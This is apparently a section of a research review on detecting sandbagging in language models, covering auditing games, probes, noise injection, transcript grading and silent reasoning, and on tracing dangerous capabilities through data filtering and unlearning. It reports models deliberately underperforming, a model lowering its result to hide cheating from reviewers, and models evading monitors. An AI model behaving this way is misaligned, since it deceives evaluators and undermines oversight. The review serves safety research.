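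Testers can also ask a model whether it sandbags. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B wrongly answered yes to 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for 6 of 11. Confessions from these models are therefore weak evidence.

### The auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, ran a blind test of evaluators in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. For each game, a red team prepared five models, some of which held back on at least one test. A blue team of three or four people had to identify those models and the tests on which they held back. The teams played an easy trial game and then a harder final game, with ten different models in all.

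The sandbagging models were password-locked, which let the red team prove that the models were holding back. Each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it. A normal model could score at most 5 points below the model it came from. The red team could also give any of the models odd but harmless habits to confuse the blue team.

The blue team did not know how the red team had made the models. It could not compare them with one another, but it could compare them with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be normal. In the final game, it had 160 person-hours to investigate the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them. A verdict counted as correct if the team put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagging model, or at 50% or less for a normal one.

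In the trial game, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading transcripts and became moderately suspicious of the other. It did not suspect any of the three normal models. The blue team did much worse in the final game. The table gives its estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
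| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Normal, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Normal, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Normal, a disguised copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Someone who called every model normal would have been right about three but missed both sandbagging models. The blue team wrongly suspected all three normal models at first and two of them at the end. Its real beliefs were probably less extreme than the percentages it gave, because it could win only by giving confident estimates.

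### What reading and prompting achieved

In the first phase, the blue team relied mostly on *black-box* methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They read transcripts with help from AI agents and tried a range of prompts to see whether scores would jump. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, where its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, and concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five models fit for release.

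Meanwhile, normal models seemed to be holding back. Baobab was performing about as well as it could, but one AI agent noted its score of 49.9% on a set of hard science questions and suggested that it might be aiming for 50% to look neither weak nor strong. Yew was the blue team's trusted reference model, padded with layers that do nothing so that it seemed larger. The team expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable, and became suspicious when it did things like repeating commands that had already failed.

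Prompting was no more reliable. One prompt raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 8 points, and the blue team correctly concluded that Oak was probably holding back there. But some prompts also improved normal models' scores, including apparently irrelevant ones. The blue team had tried Bible verses, expecting them not to help a normal model. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did, so assuming that the model with the largest gains was the likeliest sandbagger would have led to the wrong conclusion. When asked to incriminate themselves, the sandbagging models did so no more often than the normal ones.

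### Probes and other internal readings

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates some property from them. A linear probe multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

The blue team told each model to play either an honest or a dishonest character and recorded its activations as it processed true or false statements. The team then chose the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* to give high scores for the dishonest character and low scores for the honest one. If the probe gave high scores during a test, the model might be deceiving the testers.

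This worked on Cedar, whose probe scores were well above the reference model's on many tests. No other model showed such a consistent rise. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the scores were lower when Cedar had its password and was no longer holding back. The blue team would have done somewhat better in the first phase if it had followed the probes, but it did not trust them enough.

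The blue team had some reason not to rely on the probes. They also reacted strongly to double negatives, and the red team had given Baobab and Oak a habit of using these to trigger them. Maple's scores looked high too, but only because the blue team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The effect disappeared with a larger and more varied set. The probe for Oak did not work at all. When the blue team told Oak to underperform, its probe scores did not rise, so the team knew to ignore them.

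Choosing the comparison text is a lasting problem for testers who use probes. They need text on which the model is certainly not holding back, and they can be surer of this for casual conversation than for something like a hacking test. But the less the text resembles the test, the more likely the probe's scores on the two are to differ for reasons unrelated to holding back.

After the game, the researchers tried probes trained on sandbagging, which did about as well as the first ones and still missed Oak. They also tried *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret. Some features in Cedar and Oak related to errors or withheld answers. However, the most active feature in the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B during the tests related to refusing unethical requests, although the model was not refusing anything. A blue team might well have taken that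 feature for a sign of sandbagging too.

Another method that reads a model's internal state did very well on a related problem. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained an addition to a model that they switch on only after the model has answered. It then writes a review of the answer using the model's internal state. They tested it on a model that other researchers had trained to slip certain invented quirks into its answers and never admit it. The addition flagged 96.6% of the answers with a quirk and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama model that read the same answers caught 46.1% of those with a quirk.

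Half of the answers in that test had a quirk. If 1 in 100 did, only about 17% of the flags would be right. Dietz and colleagues also did not test the method on sandbagging.

### Training on a single example

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned a copy of a model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model. The team hoped one example would be enough to undo sandbagging but too little to teach a normal model much. Cedar's scores rose sharply, exceeding those it reached with its password, and the blue team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

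The method was less successful at clearing normal models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it. The reference model also gained 10 points on one set of reasoning tasks. Most models rose to nearly 100% on a test of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), but this means little because the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

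Oak shows how a failed search can mislead testers. The blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking challenges, so it trained Oak on other tasks. Training on a science question had raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar held back broadly. Oak held back only on hacking, so training it on other tasks did not improve its hacking. The blue team took this as evidence that Oak was normal and dropped its correct suspicion.

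The researchers later trained Oak on one hacking example, and its score rose by about 35 points. They believe this result would have persuaded the blue team. The team never had time to train Yew, but would probably have cleared it if it had. With both corrections, the team would have been right about four of the five models but would still have suspected Baobab.

But Oak's password had raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so some of the gain from training must have come from ordinary under-elicitation or from the example itself. A tester who saw only the 35-point gain would have been right to suspect Oak but would have greatly overestimated how much it was holding back.

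Training Cedar and Oak to stop refusing did not help. Their refusals fell to almost zero, but their test scores mostly fell too. This supports treating refusal and sandbagging as separate problems.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. They recommend that developers train models on the dangerous-capability tests themselves, which should also help with unintentional underperformance. This is good advice for measuring a capability, because a developer can find out whether a model can write exploits without knowing why it first failed. The reason still matters for other decisions. A tester can fix a poor prompt, but deliberate failure would cast doubt on all of that model's other results.

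### How far the game's results carry over

With ten models and only one blue team, the researchers could not estimate how often such methods catch a sandbagging model, and they offer no statistical guarantees. Both sandbagging models in the final game came from Llama 3.3 70B, and all the tests had clear right answers. The researchers tried some methods, including sparse autoencoders, only after they knew which models were sandbagging, and that knowledge makes convincing signs of sandbagging much easier to find.

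Training on one example might also work less well on a real sandbagging model. Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that holds back to pursue its own goal. Such a model might perform well whenever it recognises that it is in training and keep underperforming elsewhere.

In other ways the game may have been harder for the blue team than real testing. The red team trained the models directly to hold back, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A real model might have to work out when and how to underperform, and testers could then read its reasoning. The rules also barred the blue team from working out which original models it had been given. A developer knows its own model's history and can compare the model with earlier versions, though outside testers often can't.

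### Adding noise to the model

Training on the task requires at least one good solution, which testers may not have for a skill beyond human experts. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that needs no solutions. Testers add small random numbers, called noise, to the model's parameters and give it the test again. The noise should normally lower the score. If the score rises substantially, the noise may have disrupted whatever was making the model hold back without doing much damage to the skill itself.

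They tried about 100 strengths of noise with five random patterns each, took the highest score, and divided it by the score without noise. A model that went from 40% to 60% would have an *improvement ratio* of 1.5. Normal models usually have a ratio slightly above 1, because the highest of several hundred scores is partly luck.

In the first results, the average ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for normal models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging ones, depending on the model and the test. A classifier that used only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time about models it had not seen before. The gap was narrowest for Llama 3 8B on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the set of questions about hazardous knowledge, where the ratio was 1.07 for the normal model and 1.18 for the sandbagging one.

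In one experiment, Mistral Large underperformed without being told to. After reading a note that gave it a reason to score badly on a mathematics test, it got 66.6% of 30 problems right, while two noisy versions of the model solved all 30. The original openly wrote that it would give a wrong answer, and the noisy versions did not mention the note. This was the only such case, though, and reading the model's reasoning would have been enough to catch it.

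Tice and colleagues warned that noise might work less well on harder tests, because difficult skills may break more easily. The auditing game's researchers found roughly this when they tried the method on Cedar and Oak. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were holding back and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. The difference was statistically significant, but individual results varied by more than the gap between the averages. Cedar reached 1.25 on two of the tests, but it also improved with noise when it had its password and was not holding back. The method may be detecting any underperformance, deliberate or not. It also takes many runs, which would be expensive for hacking tasks that last hours.

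### Anthropic's check of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports a check of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, 403 from the final model and 597 randomly sampled from biology tests of a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy, and for anything else that seemed concerning. A researcher then reviewed the 20 transcripts that scored above a low threshold, all of which came from the final model's work on automated AI research tasks.

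Most cases had an explanation other than sandbagging. In four, the model found a way to cheat but decided against it and accepted a lower score. In five, it submitted a good answer to a task about getting another model to give drug-making instructions, and only then said that it would not take part.

One transcript showed possible sandbagging. The model had to predict some data, and it had found the correct values on the computer, where it was not supposed to look. It reasoned that predictions with almost no error would look suspicious to a human reviewer, so it submitted a less accurate set. Anthropic does not consider this a central example of sandbagging, because the model wanted to hide its cheating rather than its ability. That is a fair reading if the model's written reasoning reflects its actual motive. Still, the model deliberately lowered its result because of how a reviewer might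 react, and Anthropic had not seen this pattern in similar tests of earlier models.

The check is useful against sandbagging that leaves visible signs. None of the 597 biology transcripts was flagged, which by the 3/*n* rule suggests that fewer than about 0.5% of such transcripts would be flagged. This limit does not cover sandbagging that the grader cannot recognise. The check did not test the grader on models known to sandbag, and no researcher reviewed a sample of the other 980 transcripts. The blue team found no signs of sandbagging in Cedar's transcripts, so a model like Cedar might well have passed.

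The grader may also have been too lenient. In a separate test, Anthropic asked several models to rate how safely the writer of a transcript had behaved, telling them in some cases that the writer was Claude and in others that it was another company's model. Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured transcripts attributed to Claude in three of the four versions of this test. It is not known whether this affected the sandbagging check, but it would have been sensible to add an outside grader.

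### Reasoning that nobody can read

Checking transcripts works best when a model has to think in writing. Anthropic looked for hidden messages in Mythos Preview's written reasoning by training two copies of the underlying model, one on the original reasoning and the other on a paraphrase that would have erased any such messages. Both did about equally well on mathematics, which suggests that the words mean what they appear to mean. But the experiment could not show what the model had left out. When Anthropic told models to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Mythos Preview succeeded only 4–5% of the time, but this was more often than earlier models because its written reasoning stayed on the main task and did not mention the harmful one.

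Newer models can do much more reasoning without writing it down. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

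Other researchers have found a similar jump. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5.5's time horizon at about three minutes on a wider range of tasks and estimates that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the newer model's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, although the tasks were almost too easy for it and the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. At the earlier pace, going from 3 minutes to the middle of the 15-to-40-minute range would have taken about three years.

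Skill at doing mathematics without writing out the reasoning weakens one of the better hopes for catching a model that sandbags, though it is not evidence that a model does so. Deciding to get one question wrong takes little thought, but underperforming convincingly across a whole test takes planning, and Taylor and colleagues hoped in 2025 that models would have to do that planning in writing. A model that can silently solve problems that would take a student half an hour may not need to write its plan down.

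OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that when it pushed the model to evade monitoring, the model could sandbag on evaluations without detection. This shows that the model can hide sandbagging, but not that it tends to. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) points out that current systems still seem fairly bad at concealment, and that AI agents that recently broke into other companies' systems left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in computer logs. But sandbagging on a multiple-choice test may leave only a wrong answer, whereas breaking into a network requires many actions that a log can record.

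The problem will probably grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining and some changes in model design make models better at reasoning without written steps, so developers may weaken this safeguard by making better models. In a post quoted by The Stack, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said that monitoring written reasoning currently has no good substitute.

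Developers can at least measure how much their checks miss. AISI has published the models from the auditing game, so a company could mix transcripts from Cedar and Oak with those of normal models and count how many its grader catches. It could also fine-tune a copy of its own model on the most important dangerous tasks. Anthropic did not do that fine-tuning when it tested whether Mythos Preview could evade safeguards, and it acknowledges some risk that the model was sandbagging in those tests.

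## Tracing a capability to its source in training

Once testers are confident that a model has a dangerous ability, how the developer should respond depends on where the ability came from. If the model learned virology from a particular set of papers, the developer can leave those papers out of the next training run and lose little else. If it learned to attack software by practising software repair, removing that practice would also weaken the repair skill the developer wanted.

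A correct answer can come from a remembered passage or from general skill, and the finished model's answers rarely show which. The most direct way to find out is to train the model again without the suspected material.

### Twin models

In the ideal experiment, researchers train two models, one with the suspect data and one without. The models have the same design and size and are trained on the same amount of text, so the researchers replace the suspect data with harmless text for the second model. Suppose that guessing scores 25% on a test of the side capability, the first model scores 65%, and the second scores 35%. The suspect data then account for 30 of the first model's 40 points above chance, and the other 10 come from something else. If the two models are equally good at the target skill, the developer can drop the suspect data with little loss.

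Comparing a model trained with a source to one trained without it can mislead when either of two sources is enough to teach the capability. A model might be able to learn to write exploits from either published accounts of attacks or coding practice. Removing only the accounts would then change very little, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the accounts had taught the model nothing. They would need four models to detect this: one trained with both sources, one with neither, and one with each source alone.

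Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the cost of such experiments is a barrier for most academic and non-profit groups, while the companies that could pay for them reveal very little about their pretraining.

### Filtering out biology and weapons text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of these experiments, run by Biderman's group and AISI. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For the others, they removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list of words associated with biological threats. The stricter version of the filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Much of the removed text was probably harmless biology.

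The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model has to judge each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

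Fine-tuning gave further evidence that the knowledge was missing and not just hidden. A few examples can bring out a hidden skill, but the filtered models remained substantially resistant to relearning the knowledge through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Resistance lasted less than a tenth as long in models with safeguards added after pretraining.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when given it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read a technical passage and apply it, which the models had learned from all their other text. A model with a search tool could therefore look up some of what it never learned, though the person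 using it could often run the same search.

The researchers also fine-tuned the filtered models on documents containing false biology, expecting scores to fall further, but scores often rose. False statements can't teach correct facts, so the models had probably learned shortcuts for answering questions that sound like biology. Some of the gap in test scores between the filtered and unfiltered models could also reflect shortcuts rather than knowledge.

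Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small AI classifier to score documents for harmfulness, then trained pairs of models, one with the highest-scoring documents and one without them. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would get 25%, so filtering removed a third of the margin above chance. It caused no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, code, prose or ordinary chemistry and biology.

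The source of the remaining two-thirds is less clear. The classifier may have missed some harmful documents, or ordinary chemistry and biology may be enough to answer some of the questions. The experiment also had little capability to trace, because even the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance.

The choice of filter made a large difference. One classifier had done best at recognising harmful documents written by an AI model. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on the documents the small classifier had flagged, the resulting model did slightly *better* on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the AI-written ones. A twin experiment that finds no effect may therefore mean only that the filter removed the wrong text.

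A model can also learn a capability from passages in documents that are mostly about something else. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore tried removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

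In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens worked far better than removing whole documents. The token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

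### Saved versions and smaller models

A developer who can't afford to train a large model twice can test copies saved during training. If the score on a test of a dangerous capability jumps soon after the model starts training on a new collection of chemistry papers, those papers are an obvious candidate for the source. If the score rises steadily alongside the target skill, a source common to both is more likely. This method costs little because developers save such copies anyway, but it gives much weaker evidence than a second training run would. Several parts of the training may change at about the same time, and a model may train on the relevant facts long before it is capable enough to use them.

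Testing saved copies of both twins is more informative. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the missing parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In the models with 650 million parameters, filtering harmed predictions about viral proteins more at each successive saved copy they checked, while predictions about other proteins hardly changed. A researcher who stopped early would have underestimated how much the viral data mattered. Even the last copies may understate its effect, because the training runs were less than a third as long as those for the original version of this model.

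Smaller twins have a similar problem. The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and tested how well each could rank mutations by their measured effects on a protein. For viral proteins, filtering made a statistically significant difference only at the two largest sizes. Someone who had trained only the three smaller pairs could have concluded that the viral data contributed nothing to this skill. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering had more effect on larger models. Comparing small twins therefore probably underestimates what the suspect data would teach a large model, at least for knowledge of this kind. For a skill like writing exploits, the comparison may give no estimate, since neither twin could do it.

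The protein study also comes closest to measuring how much of a side capability comes from the suspect data and how much from everything else. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, the average rank correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196. In the models trained without viral proteins, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, the unfiltered and filtered models improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. So roughly a third of the improvement on viruses came with general skill at proteins, and filtering out viral proteins could not have removed that part.

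The loss varied widely between virus families. Most of it was in one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned especially well. In some other families, filtering made almost no difference. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the results.

Fine-tuning on harmless data produced another sign that models use some of the same skill for viral and non-viral proteins. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins only, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed 0.091 ahead, so it had learned something from the viral data that the harmless data could not replace.

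### Evo 2, a genome model without human viruses

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that processes DNA the way a language model processes text. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains that its developers left viruses that infect organisms such as animals, plants and humans out of the training data. Researchers still used Evo 2 in a project to design viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses may one day help treat infections.

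Evo 2 at first did very badly on viruses that infect humans, as its developers had intended. Two groups then tested how much of the missing ability they could restore. One group, Black, Hanke and colleagues (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, 2025), fine-tuned the model on genetic sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, this partly restored the abilities that the developers' filter was meant to prevent.

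In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and measured three abilities, the simplest of which was predicting the genetic sequences of human viruses. After fine-tuning on some virus species, Evo 2 became about as good at predicting a closely related species it had not seen as at predicting harmless DNA from its original training. The improvement carried over much less to more distant relatives, and in one of two such cases it did not carry over significantly.

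The next test was to rank mutations in viral proteins by their measured effects. Fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. This shows that the filter's effect is reversible, but it provides little evidence about what Evo 2 had already learned, because the fine-tuning used the kind of data that the developers had removed.

Probes are more relevant to that question. Wei and colleagues left Evo 2 unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activations, using a small share of the mutation measurements. The probe reached a correlation of 0.159 on the rest, nearly as high as the fine-tuned model's. They conclude that Evo 2 already encoded knowledge of the effects of mutations in human viruses, although it had never been trained on those viruses.

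But the probe learns from labelled examples, so some of the skill may come from the labels. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with no training on genomes. Evo 2 did 52.8% better, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.10 for Llama. So a probe could reach about two-thirds of Evo 2's correlation without a genome model. The remainder is decent evidence that Evo 2 learned something from the DNA of other organisms that also applies to viruses.

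The third test was predicting how deadly influenza strains are to mice. The best probe on Evo 2 reached a correlation of 0.46, which is 77% higher than the best one on Llama but accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between strains. The result covers a single type of virus, and picking the best of many layers tends to inflate the score. Wei and colleagues describe the model's abilities as limited and "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes".

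Neither study had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues point out that without knowing how well such a model would perform, nobody can say what share of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored. Wei and colleagues used ESM-2, a protein model trained with viral data, as a substitute, and Evo 2 came close to its performance after fine-tuning. But ESM-2 differs from Evo 2 in design and training, and it is easy to match because it is relatively poor at predicting mutations in viruses.

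Maiwald and colleagues got a clearer result by comparing matched models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins brought even the largest filtered model back to the unfiltered level for less than $80 in computing costs. Filtering can therefore help identify where an ability came from, but it is not much of a barrier to someone who has the model's parameters and the missing data.

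### Removing a capability after training

*Unlearning* means changing a finished model so that it loses a particular ability or piece of knowledge. It is much cheaper than training a twin, and it might also help trace a capability, because an ability that a developer can remove without harming the target skill is presumably separate from that skill. In practice, unlearning often damages related knowledge as well.

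Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, attributes the damage from unlearning to parts of the model that harmful and harmless requests both use. Checking a software repair and planning an attack involve the same vocabulary and many of the same concepts, so the two requests produce similar activations in much of the model. Each layer multiplies its activations *h* by a weight matrix *W*. If unlearning changes the weights by Δ*W*, the layer's output changes by Δ*W* *h*. To leave harmless requests unaffected, Δ*W* *h* must be zero for all of them.

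The activations from a harmful request can be split into a part made up of directions that harmless requests also use and a part that is distinct:

*h*(harmful) = *h*(shared) + *h*(distinct)

Any change that protects harmless requests has no effect on the shared part, so

Δ*W* *h*(harmful) = Δ*W* *h*(distinct)

When unlearning protects what a harmful request shares with harmless ones at a given layer, it can change only what is distinct about the harmful request. If nothing is distinct, unlearning at that layer can't change the response to the harmful request without also changing the responses to harmless ones. Ordinary unlearning methods don't protect the shared part, so they change it too.

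Ronchetti's method does enforce it approximately, using a sample of harmless requests. In the final quarter of the layers, those requests took up only about 8% of the available directions on average, which seems to leave plenty of room. Yet the method only modestly reduced scores on multiple-choice questions about hacking. One version lowered the score of Granite, which has about 3 billion parameters, from 38.4% to 31.5%, and that of the slightly larger Gemma from 41.1% to 39.1%. Guessing would score 25%, so Granite lost about half of its margin above chance and Gemma about an eighth. Both kept at least 99.6% accuracy on matched harmless questions. The reductions may be modest because much of the hacking knowledge lies in the shared part, or because the method is weak.

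*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) measured the damage from four existing methods for removing harmful uses of a concept. The researchers assembled 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless uses, covering 68 concepts such as encryption and social engineering. They trained models on both uses and then tried to remove the harmful ones. An AI judge scored the answers for harm and helpfulness, and the difference between the two scores shows how well a model separates harmful uses from harmless ones. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Gradient ascent trains a model to make the harmful answers less likely, while RMU scrambles the model's internal response to harmful text. Both are also designed to preserve the harmless uses.

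| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm score | Helpfulness score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on both uses | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained only on harmless uses | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed most of the harm but also most of the usefulness. RMU did better, but reached only half the separation of the model that had never trained on the harmful examples. The comparison with that model shows that most of the damage came from crude unlearning methods. Without it, the unlearning results might suggest that the harmful and harmless uses were inseparable.

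However, the comparison isolates only the effects of the last stage of training, because both models started from the same pretrained Llama, which may already have had a good deal of knowledge about these subjects. The scores also reflect a model's willingness to answer as well as its ability. Kale and Harris left out the most dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism.

Unlearning also tends to be shallow. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text. The same fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' scores. Encyclopedia articles are unlikely to have taught the missing biology in such a short time, so the knowledge must have survived the circuit breaking.

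A developer can use this difference to trace a capability. If the capability returns after a little unrelated training, the model still had it. If it does not return, the removal method may have been thorough, or it may have damaged skills that the capability depends on.

### Knowledge that can be filtered and skills that are shared

Filtering has worked best on knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering suppresses specialised biology knowledge but has been much less dependable against offensive language. Answering a question about a virus takes precise facts that few documents contain, while a model can produce offensive language using common words that appear throughout the data.

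Models probably learn to find bugs from examples throughout their training data, since fixing a bug involves finding it. Bengio and colleagues use coding as an example of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but they make the point generally and cite no experiment that tested it.

The experiments described above support only half of the contrast. They removed facts about biology, medicine and weapons, or the sequences of viral proteins, and the neighbouring abilities mostly survived. None compared coding models trained with and without practice at finding bugs. The best evidence that hacking skill is shared is the improvement in Claude Opus 5, but this relies on Anthropic's description of the training, and there was no twin model for comparison.

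The two categories are also not sharply divided. About a third of the protein models' improvement on viruses came from non-viral proteins, even though viral sequences look like a clear example of separable knowledge. Separability varied between models in the *ConceptGuard* tests. "Automation" was among the three easiest concepts to separate in a small Qwen model with three of the four methods, but among the three hardest in Llama with all four.

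Hacking may divide in a similar way. Detailed accounts of how to defeat a particular browser's defences are specialised text that a classifier could find, while spotting a missing length check is part of ordinary programming. A developer could test this by training four moderately large coding models, one for each combination of including or leaving out the accounts of attacks and practice at repairing flaws, and scoring each model separately on finding, exploiting and repairing flaws. If removing the accounts greatly reduced exploitation and left repair intact, filtering would be worthwhile. If exploitation fell only when repair did, the developer would have to accept a weaker coding model or rely on refusals, monitoring and limits on who may use it.
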